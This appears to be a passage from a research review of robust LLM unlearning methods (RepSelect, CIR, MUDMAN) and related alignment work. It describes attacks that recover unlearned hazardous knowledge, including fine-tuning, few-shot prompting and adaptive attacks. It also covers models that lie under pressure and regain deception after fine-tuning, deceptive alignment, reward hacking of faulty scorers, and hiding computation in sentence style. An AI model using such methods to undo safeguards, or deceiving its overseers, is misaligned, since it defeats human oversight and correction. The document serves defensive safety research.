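RepSelect keeps the idea of filtering both ingredients and simplifies the rest. Like MUDMAN, it begins with an adversary, because unlearning can't target what the model isn't currently expressing. RepSelect's adversary is a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. A typical MLP matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has 59 million weights, while a rank-8 correction to it has about 150,000. Sondej and colleagues train the adapter on the forget set for one pass, compute the unlearning gradient G of each MLP matrix with the adapter active, and then discard the adapter.

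Next they apply singular value decomposition, which writes G as a sum of simple stripe patterns in order of size:

G = λ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are directions in the input activations and the u's are directions in the output gradients, so a single decomposition replaces CIR's two separate analyses. RepSelect shrinks the top 512 directions instead of deleting them. It multiplies the gradient's component along direction i by λ_min/λᵢ, where λ_min is the smallest of the 512 values, once on the input side and again on the output side. If the values are 20, 5 and 1, the two rounds turn them into 0.05, 0.2 and 1, so the strongest pattern becomes the weakest. The model then takes one step along the filtered gradient. Short runs had worked better in earlier experiments, because longer ones unlearned more but lost more of that unlearning to the attack.

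Sondej and colleagues now recommend a different version from the one in their main experiments. It computes the decomposition on the retain set and divides by λᵢ² instead of λᵢ. In ablations without the adversary, this version was the best or close to the best for every model and forget set. A separate comparison divided by λᵢ² throughout and varied only the texts used for the decomposition. Outside WMDP, the retain set gave better results than the forget set for all three models. For facts about famous people in Qwen3.5-9B, for example, answer probability after the attack was 23.8% with the retain set and 37.5% with the forget set. On WMDP, the retain set came within 0.8 points of the forget set. The recommended version has a clearer rationale, but there are no results for it yet from the full comparison.

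That comparison covered three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), five forget sets and five baselines (Gradient Difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL). Three of the forget sets contain knowledge: the two parts of WMDP and facts about famous people. The next section covers the other two, on animal abuse and sycophancy. Each method had 30 tuning trials. RepSelect came first in all 15 combinations of model and forget set. Measured after the attack, its reduction in answer probability was 4 to 40 times that of the best baseline, with a median of 10.

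In Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP biology, the typical probability of each correct answer token after the attack was 16.8% in the untouched model, 14.8% with NPO and 3.8% with RepSelect. NPO's drop was 2.0 points and RepSelect's was 13.0, 6.5 times as large. Before the attack, the drops were 2.3 and 14.0 points, already a ratio of about six, so both methods kept most of their unlearning. RepSelect's advantage here comes mainly from unlearning far more before it reaches the disruption limit, and only slightly from resisting the attack better. When the models wrote free answers, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared after the attack fell from 28.3% to 25.2% with NPO and to 16.9% with RepSelect, a smaller but still clear gap.

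### Other attacks

Fine-tuning was the strongest attack on RepSelect's WMDP results, but fine-tuning on ordinary biology articles or unrelated text left the answer probability at about 2%, the same as before any attack. Rounding the weights to lower precision, which can bring back unlearned knowledge, didn't change it either.

Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt without changing any weights, produced a larger gap between the methods. With five examples, NPO's score on WMDP biology in Llama returned to 0.511, almost the untouched model's 0.517, while RepSelect's stayed at 0.001. Sondej and colleagues call these scores accuracy in one place and answer probabilities in another. If they are accuracies on four-option questions, 0.001 is hard to interpret, because a model that had simply forgotten would score about 0.25 by guessing.

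The adaptive attacks assume that the attacker knows how RepSelect works. In one, the attacker applied the same shrinking to their own updates, and in the other, they trained only in directions outside their own top 512. Both recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. This is encouraging, but the researchers who developed RepSelect also designed both attacks, and they tested each on at most two models and two forget sets.

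### Are the top components really the shared ones?

RepSelect works in these experiments, but the explanation for why it works is less well supported. Sondej and colleagues argue that the top components encode content the forget set shares with benign text, while the lower ones are specific to the forget set. When they project the top components onto the vocabulary, they get words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the", which is consistent with this explanation. Their variance measurements support it less well. In one layer of Llama, the forget texts vary 4.3 times as much as the retain texts along the top ten components, but only 1.4 times as much along components 300 to 400. In Qwen, the ratio falls from 3.6 to 1.3. By that measure, the top components are the most specific to the forget set, yet Sondej and colleagues cite the falling ratio as evidence that the top components are shared. They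 also write that the top 50 components carry 36.4% of the retain variance in Llama, but their own breakdown gives only 14.4% for the top 100.

A weaker claim still holds, which is that moving a top component does more damage than moving a lower one, because retain texts vary more along it (by a factor of about twelve in Llama). For a given amount of damage, the best update divides the forget gradient in each direction by the retain variance there. It takes larger steps in the many directions where that variance is low and smaller steps in the few where it is high, even if the high-variance directions also carry more information about the forget set. This is the reasoning behind the recommended version, and it doesn't require the top components to be unspecific.

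Xiao and colleagues supply a matching account of robustness. They tracked activations through unlearning and attack, and found that the attack often reversed more than 90% of the change along the top components but much less along the minor ones. In their simplified model of training, the share recovered along a component with variance σ² after T attack steps is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

with c a constant. When a top component is 95% recovered, one with a hundredth of its variance is only 3% recovered. They note that CIR's design does not necessarily follow from the intuition about shared representations, and explain it instead by how slowly fine-tuning reverses changes in such quiet directions. They also compared removing the top components in MCU with removing the same number of middle or random ones. Removing the top ones gave the lowest accuracy after the attack on both WMDP sets, by three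 to six points. In RepSelect's own ablations, updates confined to lower components likewise left less for the attack to recover. So the choice of directions matters, whatever the top ones encode.

Sondej and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee, Proposition 1. Suppose unlearning changes nothing along the top k input directions of G, and the attacker's total update is c·G for some number c. Then the share of the attacker's update, in squared size, that falls in the directions unlearning did use is exactly

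ε_k = (λ²_{k+1} + … + λ²_d) / (λ²_1 + … + λ²_d)

With values of 20, 5 and 1 and k = 1, that is 26/426, or about 6%. The algebra is right, but the adaptive attacks are better evidence than the proposition, which depends mostly on its second assumption. G is the gradient of the original model (with the adapter active), whereas a real attacker starts from the unlearned model and takes many steps, each with a new gradient. If unlearning has changed the lower directions, the attacker's gradients may well point towards them. A small overlap between weight changes also doesn't rule out recovery, since an attacker could restore an answer through other weights.

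### How much disruption is too much?

Sondej and Yang base their rule that unlearning lasts only up to a 0.1% rise in retain loss on fifty runs, all with variants of CIR on WMDP cybersecurity. They picked 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold at which the pattern held. When they let CIR go to 1%, accuracy after the attack barely fell any further. They rejected the explanation that accuracy had reached the level of guessing, because the probability of generating the harmful answer, measured before the attack, was still falling.

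RepSelect behaves differently. On WMDP biology, Sondej and colleagues varied the limit on how far the model's word probabilities could drift from 0.003 to 0.3 (the main experiments used 0.01). Answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7% at the tightest limit to 0.5% at the loosest, while every baseline stayed above 11%. But the loosest limits also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The original model scored 71.3%, and RepSelect scored between 68.7% and 70.4% at limits up to 0.03, then 61.4% at 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3. Some of the forgetting at the loosest limits may therefore just be general damage. The two experiments measure disruption differently and use different forget sets, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the 0.1% threshold looks specific to CIR on one benchmark.

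### Comparisons nobody has run

Sondej's three methods have never been tested against one another. The RepSelect paper cites MUDMAN and TAR but includes neither in its experiments, and it does not cite CIR. CIR's published scores are accuracies and RepSelect's are answer probabilities, so they can't be compared. Xiao and colleagues tested CIR but not MUDMAN or RepSelect. RepSelect is simpler and faster than CIR, but there is no evidence yet that it removes more knowledge.

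Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Change Is Damage* that a model that has become bad at learning anything will also be bad at relearning what it lost, and so will look robust. Better versions of the usual comparisons would miss this problem. Their method, Update-Matched Unlearning, simulates an attack and applies the resulting weight change to both the defended model and an undefended reference copy. It then penalises only the remaining difference between the two on retain texts, so the defence isn't pushed to undo ordinary learning. Across four base methods, it lowered recovery under targeted retraining by 30.4 points on average and raised accuracy on newly learned tasks by 3.5.

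Their ablation justifies the worry. In one setting, a model unlearned with plain Gradient Difference reached 82.0% accuracy on a news-classification task after fine-tuning. With the rehearsed attack and a reference that had not received the update, the model recovered few of the forgotten facts but reached only 78.9% on the new task. With the matched reference, recovery was about as low and accuracy was 85.2%. Li and colleagues tested none of Sondej's methods. The concern applies most directly to MUDMAN, which also trains against a simulated attacker, but Sondej and colleagues did not check whether models unlearned with CIR or RepSelect can still learn new tasks normally.

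## Removing harmful tendencies, and Sondej's wider views on alignment

Two of RepSelect's five forget sets target harmful tendencies, one with abusive answers about animals and the other with flattering answers to users. These sets are closer than WMDP to the reason Sondej took up unlearning. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, Sondej calls removing dangerous knowledge useful but describes unlearning tendencies as the "holy grail". The tendencies to be removed include deceptiveness, power-seeking and sycophancy. They also include cruelty, sadism, spite and a propensity for conflict and extortion, which Sondej labels "s-risky", meaning that they could lead to suffering on a vast scale.

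### Why before reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Sondej considers RL the main current source of misalignment, but argues that it can only strengthen what the model already does. For example, a model that never tries to cheat on a programming test never earns a reward for cheating. On this view, developers should remove unwanted tendencies before RL begins.

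A simple case shows the logic. Suppose a model chooses among several behaviours, and a score z_a sets the probability π_a of behaviour a (through the usual softmax function). If a earns reward R_a and the average reward is J, then

∂J/∂z_a = π_a·(R_a − J)

Removal would not have to be perfect to work. If cheating earns 1 more than the average and has a probability of 1%, the slope is 0.01. At a probability of one in a billion, the slope is one billionth, and a million attempts have only a 0.1% chance of including any cheating.

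But this assumes that cheating is a single act. A model could also learn to cheat gradually, with each rewarded shortcut making a slightly bolder one more likely. Sondej allows that some tendencies may "creep in" during RL in subtle ways, and he expects tendencies to be harder to separate from general abilities than facts are.

### Roger's objections to the aim

Fabien Roger doubted that unlearning adds much here. If developers can recognise bad behaviour in the settings where they run RL, they can give it a negative reward. If they can't, they have to apply unlearning in other settings where checking is easy. The model may then learn to behave well only where checking is easy. Roger bet that unlearning would be no better at preventing this than ordinary RL with heavy penalties, applied beforehand and throughout. For real products, Roger would rather spend the time looking harder for bad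 behaviour and building training environments that expose it.

Sondej answered the first point by arguing that the two options are nearly the same. In basic RL, an output y with reward R changes the weights by

w ← w + η·R·∂log p(y)/∂w

With R = −1 and the loss L = −log p(y), this becomes w ← w + η·∂L/∂w, which is plain gradient-ascent unlearning. Any improvement in selectivity would therefore help with negative rewards too. Roger accepted this but thought "unlearning" a misleading name for training a model to do less of something, and Sondej agreed that it might be. Unlearning still differs from RL in practice, because RL penalises only what the model produces during training, while a forget set can contain behaviour that the model rarely shows.

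Sondej largely conceded the second point, agreeing that the model would probably learn to misbehave only where checking is hard, especially if developers unlearn the obvious misbehaviour while RL accidentally rewards the sneaky kind. Sondej still hopes that removing the tendency first would carry over from easily checked cases to hidden ones, but is "very unsure". An environment with both kinds of misbehaviour could test this, but Sondej considered it out of scope for the current project.

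They also discussed erosion, the way later training on unrelated material can undo a model's good behaviour. Sondej sees it as a sign that the bad behaviour was only disabled. Roger pointed out that when researchers deliberately give a model a bad trait to study it, the trait often disappears in the same way. Because erosion affects added behaviour as well as suppressed behaviour, it is weak evidence for Sondej's reading.

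### Cruelty, threats and a warning

The first experiment on removing a tendency is in an appendix to the MUDMAN paper. Sondej and colleagues took questions about harming animals, paired with abusive answers, from the public BeaverTails dataset, and used benign answers from the same dataset as the retain set. MUDMAN's mask helped somewhat. Meta-learning did not help, and they suggest that cruelty may be more "shallow" than skills and knowledge. Switching to the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is not specific to MUDMAN, had the biggest effect. They call the result a partial success.

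In the discussion with Roger, Sondej also described a test from two days earlier, in which he used a newer selective technique to remove a model's tendency to make threats. The technique did much less damage to the model than the baseline did, but fine-tuning still brought the threats back, perhaps a little more slowly. Sondej said the work needed more results.

Sondej and Yang warned that CIR might not be suited to removing tendencies, because it protects whatever recurs across many texts. Every text in a sycophancy forget set contains flattery, so CIR could end up protecting the flattery it should remove. They left the problem to future work.

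RepSelect's recommended version may solve this problem because it looks for common directions in the retain set, where the tendency is absent. However, it also outperformed the forget-set version on facts about famous people, so its advantage is not specific to tendencies.

### RepSelect on animal abuse and sycophancy

Sondej and colleagues chose animal abuse as a test for RepSelect because it requires no special knowledge, so unlearning it only involves removing a tendency. They had a language model rewrite each abusive exchange into a harmless one in nearly the same words. For example, a question about drowning an animal became one about bathing it. The baselines used these harmless rewrites as their retain set. For sycophancy, each prompt came with a flattering answer to forget and an impartial one to retain.

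On animal abuse, unlike biology, some baselines unlearned as much as RepSelect did before the attack. One pass of fine-tuning then reversed almost all of those baselines' unlearning, so RepSelect's advantage on this tendency comes from resisting the attack. Ten examples were enough for RepSelect to achieve more than half of the maximum effect.

The size of that advantage depends on the comparison. Sondej and colleagues give a 13% reduction in per-token probability on animal abuse, relative to the original model after the same attack. Over an answer of 50 tokens, the reductions multiply:

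0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001

The unlearned model is thus about a thousandth as likely to produce that particular answer, but the absolute scores look much worse. The table shows the typical per-token probability of the unwanted answers in the experiments that also tested the adaptive attack.

| Model and forget set | Original, no attack | After RepSelect | After RepSelect and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
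| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.183 |

After unlearning and the attack, Llama gives abusive answers a higher probability than the original model did. By the same multiplication, a 50-token answer is about 700 times as likely as it was originally. The attacker therefore recovers at least as much of the tendency as the model started with, though the model is still less abusive than the same attack would have made it without unlearning. On biology, by contrast, the scores stay well below their original level even after the attack.

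Neither multiplied figure measures how often the model would be abusive. At 0.178 per token, one exact 50-token answer has a probability of around 10⁻³⁷, but the model could word an abusive reply in countless other ways. Measuring the tendency would require sampling free-form answers and judging them. Sondej and colleagues checked free-form answers only on biology.

The adversary mattered more here than in MUDMAN. Without the LoRA adapter, RepSelect lost 14–66% of its gain on animal abuse, sycophancy and the facts about famous people, but nothing on WMDP. Sondej and colleagues explain that the model shows WMDP knowledge by default but mostly suppresses harmful tendencies, so the adapter has to bring them out first. This doesn't explain why the facts about famous people also benefit. The adapter also lowered Llama's forget loss by about as much on biology (3.42 to 2.64) as on sycophancy (2.05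 to 1.33), whereas one would expect a smaller drop on biology if the adapter had little to bring out there. They also don't explain why MUDMAN's adversary was useless on examples from the same animal-abuse dataset.

### Deception that depends on the situation

A tendency can also be wrong in one situation and right in another. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied models that can answer correctly but state a falsehood under pressure, such as an instruction to please the user. They asked two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models the same questions with and without pressure, and built the forget set from cases where the model answered truthfully only without pressure.

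Training the models to give the same answers under pressure as without it removed nearly all the deception, but the models also began to ignore their instructions. They kept only 2 of 30 harmless secrets, such as a surprise party, while the original models had kept 27 and 28. Tang and Khanna call this "context blindness". Their method, PACT, trains the model to acknowledge the pressure in its reasoning and then answer truthfully, and also trains it on legitimate instructions. With PACT, deception fell from 50.4% to 2.5% in one model and from 66.6% to 1.0% in the other, and secret-keeping stayed close to its original level.

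Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples undid most of this. In QwQ-32B, the share of answers flagged as deceptive rose from 2.9% to 59.3%, compared with 71.1% in the original model. In the other model, it ended above the original level. For the simpler method without acknowledgments, Tang and Khanna also tested whether such an attack merely teaches the model deception again. The same kind of attack made the original models deceptive on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly, so much of the deception that returned had probably remained in the weights.

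Two other results from the simpler method are more encouraging for Sondej's plan. Deception stayed low after a hundred further steps of training on honest answers to related questions. The effect also held when the pressure was worded differently, though lying under assigned personas fell only by half. Tang and Khanna did not test Sondej's methods or try RL that rewards deception, which would be a much harder test.

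### Shaping motives instead of actions

In March 2026 Sondej returned to RL as a co-author of *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a mostly theoretical post that distinguishes what a model tries during RL from why it tries it. "Motivation" here means high-level features of the character a model is simulating, and doesn't imply felt desires. These features persist to some extent across situations and affect how the model behaves in new ones.

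Sondej and the co-authors argue that because rewards depend on actions, a model that is nice and one that only pretends to be nice earn the same reward if they act the same way in training. They see this as a danger, but also as an opportunity, because developers might influence a model's motive without reducing its reward. For example, a model that exploits a faulty scoring program could be thinking "I'm trying to help, the environment is confusing" or "I've found an exploit". Which thought accompanies the action may affect what the model learns to do in other situations.

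As evidence, they cite work by Anthropic in which using different prompts during RL changed how a model later behaved in other settings, even though its behaviour in training stayed the same. They acknowledge that no existing result cleanly separates the effect of motives from the effect of actions.

Among other techniques, they propose robust unlearning to delete dangerous motivations so that RL can't easily recover them. This continues the 2025 aim with lower expectations. The earlier plan was for the model never to attempt the harmful act, but in the post they accept that training will sometimes reward harmful acts, whether by mistake, because power is useful for almost any goal, or because someone wants a power-seeking model. In a footnote, they also weaken the earlier premise that RL can only reinforce what is already there, since networks that start from random weights can reach superhuman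 performance through RL alone.

The post suggests that shaping a model's motives could avoid deceptive alignment, in which a model with bad motives behaves well in order to do well in training. The main objection in the comments was that deceptive alignment is itself a case of bad motives behind highly rewarded actions, so leaving the reward untouched seemed to offer no protection. The reply in defense of the post was that blocking highly rewarded actions creates pressure during training to get around the block, including through deception, whereas shaping motives need not block anything.

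That answers part of the objection. Training would put less pressure on the model to become deceptive, but it also wouldn't push an already deceptive model to change. The approach would work only if the shaping had changed the model's real motives, and the post lists as an open question whether such techniques change more than what a model says about itself.

### Chain-of-thought, personhood and consent

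Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) also studied the gap between stated and actual reasons in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tracked a model's beliefs while it wrote out its reasoning on a logic problem, to find which steps influenced the answer and which only sounded plausible. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes the approach as auditing by active intervention. Sondej noted in the comments that in some Llama examples the measured belief jumped with almost every token, too often to reflect a change of mind at each step. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) later found in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before writing any reasoning.

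In an older post, Sondej tested whether models could hide a computation in the style of their sentences. GPT-4o and an experimental Gemini model failed, but newer models have long since replaced both.

Another post argues that others can exploit a belief in the continuity of personhood for money. Alice believes that after a certain kind of swap she would live on as another, richer person, so she sends that person her money beforehand, expecting to own it afterwards. Sondej concludes that if such swaps ever became practical, minds like Alice's would "quickly get exploited out of existence", and hopes the example will make people question the belief. The example shows that the belief could be costly, not that it is false. Alice gets what she paid for by her own standards, as Sondej grants, whereas a money pump in the usual sense leaves its victims worse off by theirs.

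Sondej has also commented on a proposal to let AI systems refuse tasks, without training them to accept or refuse. Sondej liked it but expected models to consent almost every time, because training them to be eager assistants carries over to questions about consent. This expectation came mainly from conversations with Claude, not from an experiment. A model might also agree to a task and still find it frustrating. Sondej therefore suggested a "disengage bench", a set of tasks so frustrating that no sane person would agree to them, to check whether models ever refuse. The proposal also included a promise of a fair place in a future society for misaligned AIs that cooperate. Sondej replied that the promise should cover aligned AIs too, since otherwise it would reward misalignment.
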